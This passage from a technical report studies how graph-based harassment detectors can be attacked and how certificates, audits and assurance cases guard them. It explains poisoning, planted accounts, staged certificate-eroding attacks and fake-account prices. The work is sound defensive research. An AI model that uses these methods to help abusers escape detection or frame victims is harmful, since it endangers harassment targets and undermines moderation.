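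Average F1 on unaltered data rose slightly, but false alarms increased for at least one threat. For Virut, another network of infected computers, F1 stayed at 94.5 while precision fell from 97.9% to 94.7%. Given the size of the test set, this implies that false alarms rose from about 130 to about 340. In a harassment detector, each false alarm could mean flagging an innocent person.

### Better text features

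In the worked example, added links mattered most when an account's own text was ambiguous, so better text features should help. Ma, Wang and Yan (2026), in *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, tested this with eight ways of using language models to represent text. They combined each with a GCN, a GAT and GraphSAGE, and compared the resulting 24 models with ones that used older features such as word counts.

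The next table gives accuracy for the GCN before and after Nettack changed five links per target. E5-Large is a fairly small language model that the researchers trained further for each task. (The "before" figures follow from the accuracy and relative loss that the study reports.)

| Dataset | Older text features | E5-Large features |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 85.5% → 58.2% | 87.3% → 62.9% |
| Pubmed | 89.5% → 70.9% | 91.1% → 83.3% |
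| Amazon products | 84.7% → 75.1% | 88.8% → 85.8% |
| Computer science papers from 2023 onwards | 68.5% → 56.4% | 77.8% → 67.5% |

On Pubmed and Amazon products, the language model greatly reduced the damage. On the newer papers, most of its advantage was already there before the attack. Many of the language models were trained before those papers appeared, but some may have been trained on the other datasets, labels included. Ma and colleagues tested the effect of such leakage by deliberately adding test data to the training data. This raised accuracy but barely changed the proportion lost under attack, which suggests that leakage doesn't explain most of the added robustness.

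With the same E5-Large features, GraphSAGE lost about 1% of its accuracy on the newer papers, while the GCN lost 13%.

These tests probably understate the risk to small accounts, since Nettack's targets all had more than ten links. The attacker also didn't know which language model the detector used. Attacking text and links together was sometimes much more effective than attacking links alone. On Pubmed, a GCN with E5-Large features was 84.7% accurate after a large attack on links, but 77.1% accurate when the attacker also rewrote text. An abuser controls both text and links, so a test that changes only links can overstate how well language-model features protect a detector.

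### Lost accuracy and innocent links

Defences don't always reduce accuracy on clean data. Wang's pruning did, but GJDNet was more accurate than a GCN before any attack. Among the defences Mujkanovic and colleagues tested, those with higher clean accuracy also tended to be more robust. A defence can still harm particular users without lowering average accuracy.

Ngo and colleagues provide the clearest measurement of a defence removing too many links. In their test on Chameleon, a low-homophily network of Wikipedia articles, GNNGuard deleted every link. The GNN then made its predictions without the graph, so no attack on the links could change them, and its measured error under attack was zero. Galli and colleagues likewise warn that cleaning a graph can remove harmless links a detector needs, though they didn't measure how often this happens.

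None of these studies measured whose links a defence would remove on a social platform. Similarity filters would probably affect some minorities more than others. Members of a small group often have many contacts outside it because there are fewer people inside it. If they write differently from those contacts, a filter could treat the links as suspicious. Bilingual users and people who have recently joined a community might have the same problem.

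Losing these links could lead to false accusations. Suppose a text model misreads a harmless person's dialect and scores their toxicity at 0.55, while their four contacts each score 0.05. In the hand-worked detector, the contacts bring the person's score down to 0.30. A filter with a limit of 0.3 removes all four contacts, and a detector that relies on the text alone flags the person at 0.55. In the Twitter study of racial bias, using the graph seemed to correct such errors, and a filter might undo some of that benefit. The effect could be smaller where people's contacts share their dialect, because the filter would keep those links.

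## Mathematical guarantees and their limits

A robustness certificate is a proof that no manipulation within a stated budget can change a particular prediction, however much the attacker knows about the detector. A failed attack does not prove this, because another attack within the same budget might succeed.

The hand-worked detector is simple enough to certify with a little algebra. It flags an account with a toxicity of 0.6 and four neighbours at 0.8. An added neighbour lowers the score most if its toxicity is 0. Four such neighbours lower the score to exactly 0.50, which is still enough for a flag, so no set of four additions can remove the flag, but five can.

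For a trained GNN $f$, a certificate for account $v$ means that

$$f(G', v) = f(G, v) \quad \text{for every } G' \in \Phi(G)$$

where $\Phi(G)$ is again the set of graphs the attacker could produce within the budget. Researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test items that the model classifies correctly and that provably keep their label. It is a lower limit on accuracy in the worst case, whereas accuracy under any single attack $G'_0$ is an upper limit:

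$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \min_{G' \in \Phi(G)} \text{acc}(f, G') \;\le\; \text{acc}(f, G'_0)$$

When the outer two figures are far apart, either the attack was too weak or the certificate was too cautious.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing makes thousands of copies of the graph, deletes accounts and links at random from each, and classifies the target in every copy. It then gives the target the most common label. An added account can affect the classification only in copies where it survives the deletions, so if the most common label has a large enough lead, a few added accounts can't change the result.

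*AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) tested Bi-RS, an existing method of this kind that covers added accounts, with deletion rates of 70%, 80% or 90% for accounts and the same range for links. In a simplified calculation with both rates at 70%, an added account with five links has no effect in 75% of copies, because the deletions removed either the account or all five links. Two such accounts have no effect in 56% of copies. If 90% of the original copies gave the label "abusive", at least 51% still do, and the verdict holds. A third account would break the guarantee. With both rates at 90%, the same calculation allows 14 added accounts.

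But the deletions also remove genuine evidence, and much of the protection comes from the model hardly using the graph. A real link remains in a copy only if neither it nor the account at either end is deleted, which happens in 2.7% of copies at the lower deletion rate and 0.1% at the higher one.

The guarantee is also probabilistic, since nobody can check every possible pattern of deletions. Bi-RS uses 50,000 copies to reach 99% confidence in each certificate. If a platform certified 100,000 accounts, up to about 1,000 certificates could be wrong. Certification is also slow, taking almost 17 hours on Pubmed, a citation network of 19,717 papers.

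### Exact verification

An exact verifier either proves that no permitted change alters the prediction or produces a change that does.

The method treats the trained model as a set of equations. Each link that an attacker could change becomes a yes-or-no variable, and the budget limits how many of them can differ from the original graph. A solver then searches for any combination that gives a wrong label at least as high a score as the current one. To shorten the search, the verifier first calculates, layer by layer, the highest and lowest values each representation could take. If the current label still scores highest with the least favourable values, no search is necessary.

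*Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, August 2025) presents the verifier GNNev, which handles three ways of combining information from neighbouring nodes (sum, mean and maximum). Liu et al. tested it on three-layer models, using citation networks and two graphs from research on review fraud, one with 11,944 Amazon reviewers and the other with 45,954 Yelp reviews.

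Those sizes overstate what GNNev can handle. The researchers verified 1,000 items from each fraud graph, chosen from those with at most 200 others within three steps. The average Amazon reviewer has about 29 direct links, so many ordinary reviewers would have far more than 200 others within that distance. In the test of added links, the attacker could add only one incoming link to each item in the graph, and the researchers had picked that link at random. An abuser can choose whom to follow, so a certificate against only those links offers little protection.

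GNNev did find, however, that among the models tested on the Amazon graph, those that average over neighbours were the easiest to mislead by changing links. For one such model, changing only the length of a reviewer's username, to anything from 1 to 10, altered the classification of 29.1% of the sampled reviewers. This changes features rather than structure, but a platform would want to find such a flaw before using a model.

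*Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (Lu, Tan and Benedikt, 2025) introduced a faster verifier, Roblight, two months later. Roblight runs a quick check that can return "safe", "unsafe" or "unknown", instead of giving the whole problem to a general solver. If the result is unknown, it sets one uncertain link as present or absent and checks again. The tests on the Cora citation network used four-layer models that average over neighbours, with budgets of one, two, five and ten links. Roblight solved all 10,832 cases within 300 seconds each, while GNNev solved 7,473.

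Roblight can also find the exact number of changes that a prediction withstands. For the averaging model on Cora, about one in five papers (535 of 2,708) had a predicted topic that could be changed by deleting a single link. But the tests on individual nodes covered only deletions, in graphs of 183 to 3,312 nodes. Exact verification is NP-complete, so no known method avoids very long searches in the worst case.

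The search can take too long even on small graphs. A comment thread can have as few nodes as the molecules on which both teams tested whole-graph classifiers, but with a budget of five deleted links, GNNev finished only 152 of 600 enzyme graphs within the time limit. Both verifiers also assume a fixed set of nodes, whereas anyone can add one by replying to a thread.

### Voting over subgraphs

Li and Wang's own method, AGNNCert, gives a guarantee without noise or a long search. Its more useful version works like this:

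1. A fixed formula assigns every account to one of, say, 60 groups according to its identification number.
2. The method makes 60 copies of the graph. Each copy contains every account and its features, but only the links going out from one group's accounts.
3. The same GNN classifies the target in every copy, and each result counts as one vote.

In a GNN, an account with no outgoing links can't influence any other account. A new account has outgoing links in only one of the 60 copies, so it can change at most one vote on any other account, even if it links to thousands of them.

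Suppose a well-connected account receives 41 votes for "abusive" and 19 for "harmless". Each manipulated account can at most move one vote from the first label to the second. Ten of them could reduce the result to 31–29, and the verdict would stay the same. Eleven could produce a 30–30 tie, and twelve could reverse the result. In general, the verdict withstands

$$M = \left\lfloor \frac{c_a - c_b - \tau}{2} \right\rfloor$$

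manipulations, where $c_a$ and $c_b$ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, and $\tau$ is 1 if the runner-up wins ties and 0 otherwise. This gives 10 or 11 here. The twelfth account would succeed only if all twelve fell into different groups and each changed a vote, so the true number an attacker needs could be much higher.

#### What the guarantee assumes

The proof covers only manipulation after training, so the model must have been trained on clean data. Existing accounts must also stay in their groups when new accounts appear, so the formula uses a fixed number.

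The guarantee also doesn't seem to cover changes to the target's own features. The proof limits how far a manipulated account can influence other accounts, but the target's features appear in all 60 copies, so rewriting its profile could change every vote. The same problem arises if the features include a follower count, as they do in some detectors of hateful users, because one new follower would alter the target's features in every copy.

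The method counts a new account as one manipulation, but it counts each new link between existing accounts separately. If the detector ignores the direction of links, an abuser can exceed a budget of ten by following eleven strangers from an existing account.

#### What the accuracy figures mean

Li and Wang report a certified accuracy of about 70% against 200 manipulations on the node classification datasets, and about 60% against ten manipulations for classifiers of whole graphs. Against added accounts, the method also certified more predictions than Bi-RS, and it took less than a minute on Pubmed. It usually reduced ordinary accuracy only slightly. On Pubmed, a GCN's accuracy fell from 86% to 82%.

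The figure of 200 is less impressive than it sounds. A vote can never withstand more manipulations than half the number of copies, so a budget of 200 requires at least 400 copies. In Cora-ML, one of the networks tested, papers have 5.6 links on average. A paper with six links has neighbours in at most six of the 400 copies. In the remaining copies, at least 394, the GNN classifies the paper by its own text alone and gives the same answer every time. The certificate is strong for such papers because their links have little effect on the vote.

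This would be a serious drawback in detecting coded abuse. The earlier account's text has a toxicity of only 0.25, but its four neighbours are at 0.8, so the hand-worked detector flags it at 0.525. If the detector used a vote over 60 copies and classified an account without neighbours by its text, at least 56 of the votes would be for "harmless". The account would go undetected, and the certificate would guarantee this wrong verdict against at least 25 manipulations.

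Using fewer copies would give the neighbours more influence but reduce the largest budget the method can certify. An account with several hundred links has neighbours in most of the 60 copies, so the method keeps more of the graph's evidence about such accounts than about those with few links.

Unlike exact verification, voting works on large graphs. On a network of 2.4 million Amazon products, AGNNCert certified some predictions against up to 50 manipulations. With 80 copies, its ordinary accuracy was 68%, compared with 72% for the undefended model, and classification took 107 seconds instead of 1.1.

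### Guarantees for poisoned training data

Poisoning is harder to certify because each possible change to the data could produce a different model. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) adapts the voting method to this problem. Its system, PGNNCert, trains a separate classifier on each copy of the graph. A planted account has outgoing links in the training data of only one classifier, so it can corrupt at most one vote.

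PGNNCert withstands up to 25 manipulations in node classification and 30 in whole-graph classification. These are the most that a vote among the default 50 and 60 classifiers, respectively, could certify, and many predictions have much weaker guarantees. On a set of protein graphs, certified accuracy fell from 78% with no manipulation to 47% with five changed links, 10% with ten, and zero with fifteen.

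The actual damage may be smaller than the guarantee allows. On Cora-ML, with 60 classifiers, 58.8% of predictions were both correct and certified against 25 manipulations. Metattack, the early poisoning attack, reduced accuracy from 67.5% to 66.1% with 40 changes. Accuracy under the worst possible 25 changes therefore lies between 58.8% and 67.5%.

#### False labels

The PGNNCert guarantee doesn't cover false labels. All of PGNNCert's classifiers train on the same labelled accounts, so a single wrong label could affect every vote. The guarantee also assumes that none of the labelled accounts were planted.

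This gap matters wherever user reports feed the training data. Facebook's Deep Entity Classification took some of its approximate "abusive" labels from reports. If reviewers or other checks don't catch false reports, a group that repeatedly reports its victim could train the detector to classify people like the victim as abusive. The group wouldn't need to add any links, and mass reporting takes much less skill than choosing which accounts to connect.

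Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues developed the first exact certificate against false labels for neural networks in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024). It relies on the neural tangent kernel, which measures how strongly a small training step on one example would change the model's output for another. In an extremely wide network, this kernel stays fixed during training, so researchers can calculate the trained model's predictions without training it. They can then write the attacker's choice of labels and its effect on the model as one problem for a solver.

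One test used two topics from Cora-ML, with ten labelled papers for each, and let the attacker change one of the 20 labels. APPNP, a variant of message passing, had a certified accuracy of 79%, compared with 53% for GraphSAGE and 23% for a network that ignored links. Here the graph made the classifier more robust, probably because the links supplied evidence that didn't depend on the false label.

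The ranking of models by robustness changed with the data. A GCN with extra connections between its layers ranked first on two topics from Citeseer, and a simplified GCN ranked first on artificial graphs.

The ranking also depended on whether the researchers certified predictions separately or together. A separate certificate assumes that the attacker changes the labels that do the most damage to one prediction. But the attacker can choose only one set of false labels for training the model, and that set won't be the worst choice for every prediction. With four of the 20 Cora-ML labels changed, the researchers couldn't certify any single prediction, yet they could prove that more than 40% of the predictions would stay the same under any one attack. The joint figure is useful for estimating overall damage, but the separate one is more relevant to a person whom someone wants to frame.

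For a GCN on Cora-ML, the share of predictions that these joint guarantees certified to survive fell from 86% with one false label to 56% with two and 47% with three. Further false labels then lowered the share only slightly for a while, and the researchers don't know why.

#### Poisoned features

A related certificate, QPCert, covers small changes to the features of training nodes. It also covers backdoors, in which the attacker manipulates both the training data and the item to be classified later. Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*. When the attacker could slightly alter all the labelled nodes, every GNN they tested had higher certified accuracy than a neural network that ignores links. In artificial graphs, more links made a GCN more robust to small changes but less robust to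 large ones.

QPCert's guarantees are close to the true limit for small changes but become too conservative as the changes grow. An abuser who can rewrite a whole profile might easily exceed the small changes QPCert allows. QPCert also assumes that the links in the graph stay the same.

Both kernel-based certificates hold with certainty only for infinitely wide networks. For real networks, they hold with high probability, and only if the network is wide enough. Both methods slow down as the number of labels grows, because each label adds two or three yes-or-no variables to the search. Sabanayagam and colleagues reached their limit at graphs of about 3,000 nodes, most of them unlabelled. Deep Entity Classification used 240,000 labels from human reviewers in its second stage alone, far too many for either method.

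### The missing certificates for abuse detection

None of these six studies certifies a detector of hate, harassment or automated accounts. Li and Wang use fake accounts on Twitter as their main example of an attacker, but their experiments use other kinds of data. Other studies may provide certificates for abuse graphs.

| Certificate | Manipulation covered | What the graphs contain | Nodes, when classifying single items |
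|---|---|---|---|
| AGNNCert | Accounts, links and other accounts' features, after training | Papers, products, molecules, program code | 2,995 to 2.4 million |
| PGNNCert | Accounts, links and features in the training data | Papers, products, molecules, images | 2,995 to 19,717 |
| GNNev | Selected links, or features within set limits | Papers, reviewers and reviews, molecules | 2,708 to 45,954, partly sampled |
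| Roblight | Deleted links (also added ones in molecules) | Papers, university web pages, molecules | 183 to 3,312 |
| Label certificate | False training labels | Papers, political blogs, Wikipedia articles | 200 to a few thousand |
| QPCert | Small changes to features | Papers, Wikipedia articles | 200 to a few thousand |

GNNev's fraud graphs are the closest to abuse detection, because the Amazon graph includes people, some of whom are deceptive. But none of the graphs in the table has anything like the hostile replies and unrequested follows that harassment involves.

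Voting is the only one of these methods that could plausibly run on a graph the size of the Twitter retweet network today. That network has about 23 links per user, so dividing it into 60 copies would leave many users without neighbours in most of them. Testing this would show how much of GraphSAGE's advantage over text classifiers remains after the division. If none remains, a platform could get the same protection with less computation by ignoring the links.

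### What a certificate leaves open

#### Larger budgets

In the voting example, the guarantee covers up to ten manipulated accounts. What happens beyond that is unknown. Whether ten is enough depends partly on how much accounts cost.

Pile-ons are a particular problem because real people count against the budget just as fake accounts do. If 200 people attack someone, all 200 count as manipulations of the evidence about the victim. The detector would need at least 400 copies of the graph to guarantee that they can't get the victim flagged, and the victim's ordinary contacts would then hardly influence its decision.

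#### Wrong and outdated verdicts

A certificate guarantees that a verdict is stable, but the verdict can still be wrong. A detector that never flags anyone has a perfect certificate for every account, yet it misses all abuse. Certified accuracy counts only correct predictions, but like ordinary accuracy it is misleading when abuse is rare, so a platform would need separate figures for abusive and harmless accounts.

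A model can also earn a stronger certificate by being over-robust, meaning that its verdict stays the same when it should change. For an item with six links, a certificate against 200 changes guarantees the same label even if all six are replaced many times over. In harassment detection, a reformed user who has left an abusive circle would remain flagged, and this would count as a success under the certificate.

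#### Change over time

Each certificate applies to one model and one snapshot of the graph. People make genuine connections every day and the platform retrains its model, so the platform would have to recalculate its certificates regularly. This is practical for certificates based on voting, because every new classification produces a new vote count.

Recalculation also lets an attacker work in stages. Suppose ten planted accounts reduce the 41–19 vote to 31–29. The verdict holds, as the certificate guaranteed. But the next certificate is calculated as if those ten accounts were part of the genuine graph, and its budget is at most one. Two more accounts could then reverse the verdict, and only this last step would exceed that week's guarantee. A platform that recorded the vote counts would see the margin shrinking, though a genuine change of friends could look the same.

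## What assurance for a deployed graph classifier would require

A platform that relies on a graph classifier needs more evidence than certificates can supply. It must know how the classifier performs under attack and how much abuse it misses in ordinary use. It also needs a way to protect people the classifier flags by mistake. European law requires the largest platforms to study some of this, but only in general terms.

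### What the rules require

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online platforms, and EUR-Lex (2026) lists it as in force. Its strictest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under the Act's text (Council of the European Union, 2022), these platforms must assess the risks of their services every year, and before introducing a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The assessment must cover illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to mental well-being. It must also cover the role of moderation systems and the effects of "intentional manipulation of their service", including inauthentic use.

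A large platform that lets connections influence moderation therefore has a legal reason to study structural manipulation. But the DSA doesn't prescribe a test, an attacker's budget or an acceptable error rate. Platforms must take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks they find, and testing their algorithms is only one of the options the law lists.

Independent auditors check compliance with the DSA every year to a "reasonable level of assurance", which *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) describes as high but not absolute confidence that the audit has missed no misstatements. This assurance concerns legal compliance, so a positive audit doesn't mean that a classifier can withstand ten fake accounts.

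Auditors have the power to test whether a classifier resists structural manipulation. The legal definition of an audit test on EUR-Lex includes experiments and checks of algorithmic systems, and platforms should give auditors access to testing environments and staff who can operate them. However, auditors base their criteria on the platform's own benchmarks. If those benchmarks don't cover manipulation, an auditor could find the platform compliant without testing for it, although the auditor may criticise the benchmarks in the report.

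It is unclear whether any auditor has run such a test. Solarova and Pecher (2026) examined audit reports on profiling minors, recommender system transparency and the use of sensitive data in advertising. None of these topics concerns attacks on moderation classifiers. The consultancy KPMG (2026) found that audit results were steadily improving but content moderation remained a difficult area.

Platforms must also publish "indicators of accuracy" and a possible error rate for automated moderation, and the largest must break the accuracy figures down by language. In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy, a former data scientist on a company's trust and safety team, calls the information published so far essentially meaningless. Davy argues that outsiders need precision, recall and prevalence (the share of content on the platform that breaks the rules). According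 to the European Commission, a common reporting format now makes it easy to compare the volume of moderation decisions across platforms. That comparison is useful, but it doesn't measure how good the decisions are.

Article 15 of the EU's 2024 AI Act explicitly requires protection against poisoned training data and inputs designed to mislead a model, but only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The original list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring and policing but not social media moderation, so the requirement probably wouldn't apply to an ordinary harassment classifier.

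Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 also requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content, and the regulator, Ofcom, issues codes of practice on how to comply. In the United States, the standards institute NIST publishes a taxonomy that sorts attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities. The taxonomy gives testers a shared vocabulary, but it doesn't define a test for a classifier to pass.

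### An assurance case for a harassment classifier

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Its writers start with a main claim and divide it into smaller claims that evidence can support. In a good case, they also state what finding would defeat each claim, so that they can't explain away bad results later.

Suppose a platform has a GNN that scores accounts for harassment based on their posts, follows and replies. Its stated use is to help decide which accounts human reviewers examine first. It never suspends or hides an account by itself.

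The attacker in this case has a main account and up to ten others, all of which can follow, reply to and share anything public. The attacker can collect the public network and knows the classifier's general design and defences, but not its learned weights or the scores it gives. The attacker has no inside help and doesn't steal accounts. For attempts to get a harmless person flagged, the case also allows for 200 real people who join a pile-on, since a pile-on needs no fake accounts.

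The main claim could be that, for the next three months, such an attacker can't lower recall by more than five percentage points or get more than one in 1,000 harmless targets flagged. These limits are illustrative, and a real platform would have to justify its own.

| Sub-claim | Evidence needed | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Links improve detection | Comparison with a current language model that reads the same posts | The language model does as well without links |
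| Ten accounts can't hide a harasser | Recall under adaptive attacks | A stronger attack within the same budget |
| Hostile accounts can't get a harmless person flagged | Attacks on harmless accounts, including victims of real pile-ons | More than one target in 1,000 becomes flagged |
| False reports and planted accounts don't corrupt training | Retraining with planted examples, plus human checks of labels | Planted examples pass the checks and change verdicts |
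| Ten accounts is a realistic limit | Account prices and records of past campaigns | Larger campaigns, or a fall in prices |
| Reviewers correct the classifier's mistakes | Blind tests on accounts with known histories | Reviewers agree with the score when it is wrong |
| The results remain valid | Continuous sampling and repeated attack tests | Retraining, a new type of link or a fall in measured recall |

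The platform should test the first sub-claim before spending money on the rest, because if links add nothing, it can remove them from the classifier.

If links do help, the next two sub-claims need separate evidence, because a design can make escape harder without making framing any harder. Counting only incoming links had this effect in the hand-worked detector.

A voting certificate could support the claim about hiding a harasser, but only if the classifier uses the direction of links, and only for accounts whose predicted label wins the vote by a large enough margin.

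The whole case depends on the sub-claim about reviewers, because the stated use relies on a person noticing when the classifier is wrong. This sub-claim is easy to neglect because it concerns people.

### Measurements before and after release

#### Recall as the attacker adds accounts

The central measurement is recall at a fixed false positive rate. Testers choose the threshold on unmanipulated data, for example one that flags 1% of harmless accounts, and keep it unchanged when they test the attack. Adjusting it after the attack would give the classifier an unfair advantage, because a live platform doesn't know which accounts someone is manipulating.

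Let $R(k)$ be the lowest recall that any tested attack produces when the attacker has $k$ extra accounts. Testers could report it for zero, one, three and ten accounts. $R(0)$ can be lower than recall without an attack, since an attacker with no extra accounts can still follow strangers. The whole curve matters because a classifier that fails against one extra account is a much bigger problem than one that fails only against ten, even if both have the same recall at ten.

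The test needs many abusive accounts. With 1,000 of them and a recall of 80%, sampling error is about 2.5 percentage points either way. Testing the same accounts before and after the attack gives a more precise estimate of the change.

Evaluations should report results separately for new accounts and for accounts with few links. Suppose that 10% of the abusive accounts have fewer than five links, and that an attack cuts recall from 80% to 20% for these accounts but only to 78% for the others. Overall recall is still 72%, even though the classifier now misses 80% of the abusive accounts that are easiest to manipulate.

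#### Independent attacks

An independent team should design the adaptive attacks, because a defence's designers have little reason to look hard for ways to defeat it. The team should have full access to the model, even though the attacker in the assurance case doesn't. Otherwise a good result might only mean that the testers had too little time to train a surrogate model.

The team should also report how long it spent and what it tried. A platform could check the team's ability by giving it a second model with a known weakness. If the team misses that weakness, its failure to break the deployed model is poor evidence of robustness.

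The testers and the auditors would have to come from different firms. Under the DSA, a firm can't audit a platform if it provided the platform with related non-audit services in the previous 12 months. The European Commission's audit rules count outside tests of moderation performance as such services when the platform commissions them for its own use. The restriction makes sense because an auditor shouldn't judge its own tests.

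All of these attacks can take place on a copy of the graph. Nobody needs to harass real people or interfere with their accounts.

#### Tests for false incrimination

Testers should begin by measuring how often the classifier flags victims of harassment when nobody is trying to frame them. They could collect harmless accounts that have recently received many hostile replies and compare their false positive rate with that of other harmless accounts. If the victims' rate is much higher, defences against fake accounts will not fix the problem.

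They can then add hostile accounts to the copy of the graph. This test needs more targets than the one for escape because the acceptable failure rate is so low. If none of $n$ randomly chosen targets becomes flagged, the true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. Supporting a limit of one in 1,000 would therefore take about 3,000 harmless targets with no failures.

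#### Random samples of unflagged accounts

The direct way to estimate recall on the live platform is to have people review a random sample of the unflagged accounts.

This takes a lot of labour when abuse is rare. On the imaginary platform from the first section, only 200 of the 98,210 unflagged accounts are abusive. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged accounts would contain about two of these, too few for a useful estimate. On a larger platform with the same proportions, a sample of 20,000 would contain about 41, enough to place recall between roughly 75% and 85%. A large company could label that many, since Facebook's reviewers labelled 20,000 accounts a day for a month to evaluate Deep Entity Classification.

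Smaller platforms could review a larger share of accounts that score just below the threshold or have recently gained links from new accounts, then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. This finds more missed abuse for the same effort. The sample should still include some accounts of every other kind, because a successful attack may have pushed a score far below the threshold.

#### Monitoring

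After release, the platform should repeat the attack tests whenever it retrains the model or changes which links count as edges in the graph. It should also watch for gradual changes around individual accounts, such as a shrinking margin in a certified vote.

When the platform removes a fake account, it also needs to remove that account's links from the graph and recalculate the scores of every account it was connected to. Not every service does this automatically. For *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) bought fake engagement on seven platforms to test their defences. The Russian network VKontakte removed 96% of the accounts involved, but the fake engagement from deleted accounts remained active. Links left behind this way in a classifier's graph could continue to hide an abuser.

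In the same experiment, TikTok removed the fake activity on a sample of posts that the researchers showed it, but left similar activity on the other posts. A platform that fixes the weaknesses found in a test should therefore repeat the test with new targets, to check that it fixed more than the reported cases.

### What ten accounts cost

The assurance case assumes that ten extra accounts is a realistic limit. One way to check this is to convert the budget into money. If a guarantee covers $M$ accounts, an attacker needs at least $M+1$ to break it. With a price of $p$ per account, and a share $s$ of accounts that survive until the classifier uses their links, the average cost is at least

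$$C = \frac{(M+1)\,p}{s}$$

Most platforms verify new users with a code sent by text message, and vendors with thousands of SIM cards sell these verifications in bulk. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports average prices from a year of data ending in July 2025. The table's survival figures come from an experiment by Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, who checked five weeks after buying fake engagement whether the accounts that delivered it still existed. The Facebook row uses the price the university lists for Meta.

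| Platform | Price per verification | Cost of 11 accounts | Accounts removed within five weeks | Cost of 11 surviving accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | $0.08 | $0.88 | 39% | $1.44 |
| Instagram | $0.10 | $1.10 | 22% | $1.41 |
| TikTok | $0.11 | $1.21 | 4% | $1.26 |
| X | $0.10 | $1.10 | 82% | $6.11 |

A guarantee against ten accounts therefore forces an attacker to spend at least about a dollar, or six dollars on X if the accounts have to last five weeks. A successful attack may need many more accounts than the guarantee covers, but this minimum cost alone would deter hardly anyone.

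These figures cover only the text message, and an account with a convincing history would cost more. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that average prices for ready-made accounts ranged from under one to about 72 euro cents across the seven platforms, with Instagram and X the cheapest. The removal rates come from accounts that delivered bulk engagement, so accounts that stay quiet and make only a few links might last longer.

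Some verifications also fail. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US accounts on Facebook, 21% of attempts worked with one large vendor and over 90% with another. If the buyer had to pay for failed attempts, eleven working accounts at the average US price of $0.26 would cost about $13.60 from the first vendor and $3.20 from the second.

An attacker may not need to buy accounts. The university cites an earlier study in which about ten euros bought 200 fake comments on a typical post. At that rate, eleven replies would cost 55 cents. If each came from a different account and the classifier counted replies as links, they would exceed the same budget of ten links. The attacker would pay nothing for replies from people who join a pile-on willingly.

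#### How account checks change the result

Stricter sign-up checks can raise the price of an attack much more than a better certificate can. Verifying an account cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, which the university attributes to SIM card prices and photo ID rules. Eleven accounts would cost about $54 at the Japanese price.

Suppose a platform wants its guarantee to force an attacker to spend at least $100. At eight cents per account, $100 buys 1,250 accounts. A voting certificate covering that many would need about 2,500 copies of the graph, and almost every user would have neighbours in only a small share of them. At the Japanese price, 21 accounts would be enough to reach $100, so the certificate would need only about 40 copies and could keep much more of the evidence from links.

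But a high verification price in one country doesn't protect the people who live there. A fake Facebook account registered in Russia, where verifications averaged $0.08, can contact someone in Tokyo as easily as one registered in Japan. The relevant price is therefore the lowest one anywhere that buys an account able to link to the target. WhatsApp and Telegram verifications cost around a dollar, and their accounts show phone numbers, which makes foreign accounts easier to notice.

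Checks also differ in what they stop. In the 2025 experiment, Facebook and Bluesky immediately suspended accounts that the researchers had created automatically, while TikTok and YouTube let the researchers register accounts without a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop automated sign-ups. X and Instagram usually required one, but a commercial service could solve it. Someone who needs only eleven accounts could create them by hand, so blocking automation mainly helps against larger attacks. Requiring photo ID would also help against smaller attacks, but it would exclude some people with good reasons to stay anonymous, including those hiding from an abuser.

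Another option is to ignore links from new accounts for a few weeks. The last column of the table would then apply, so the delay would help most on X, where most of the fake accounts disappeared. But hate raids often use new accounts, and a classifier that waited five weeks to count their links would be useless against a raid. A platform could avoid this by using a new account's hostile replies immediately as evidence against that account, while waiting before using them as evidence about the recipient.

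### Human review and appeals

In the assurance case, the classifier only helps set the order of the review queue. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, likewise recommends that automated systems flag and prioritise content while people interpret the context.

Human review greatly reduces the risk of false incrimination, because a reviewer can see that the insults came from other accounts. It does much less to stop harassers from escaping detection. If reviewers can examine 1,000 accounts a day and an attack moves a harasser from 600th to 5,000th in the classifier's ranking, nobody reviews the harasser, and the effect is almost the same as if the classifier had made the decision itself.

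One remedy is to let the graph raise an account's priority but never lower it. The platform would calculate one score from the text alone and another from text and links, and use whichever is higher:

$$\text{priority} = \max(\text{text score},\ \text{graph score})$$

The priority can't fall below the text score, however many accounts an attacker adds. In the hand-worked detector, the abusive account that escaped detection by adding five harmless neighbours had a text score of 0.60, which would keep it in the queue.

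This guarantee is simple and isn't limited to an attack budget, but it doesn't protect the evidence that only the graph provides. The account that wrote in coded language had a text score of 0.25 and a graph score of 0.525. Adding one harmless neighbour with a score of 0.05 would lower the graph score to 0.45, and the account would escape detection. The rule also means that graph evidence can't be used to clear people whose dialect the text model misclassifies, so reviewers would have to correct those mistakes.

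Attackers could also try to fill the review queue. If a few hostile accounts can raise the scores of hundreds of harmless people, reviewers will spend their time on those people instead of on harassers. Separate queues for text scores, graph scores and user reports would limit the damage, and so would reserving a small share of reviews for randomly chosen accounts.

Reviewers need to see the posts as well as the score. Levy and Robinson object to systems that give the police a suspicion based only on account data, with no explanation or supporting evidence. A moderator who receives only a high graph score is in a similar position and may trust it. To test for this, the platform could give reviewers harmless accounts with high scores and abusive accounts with low ones, without telling them which cases are tests. It could also hide the score until the reviewer has made a decision.

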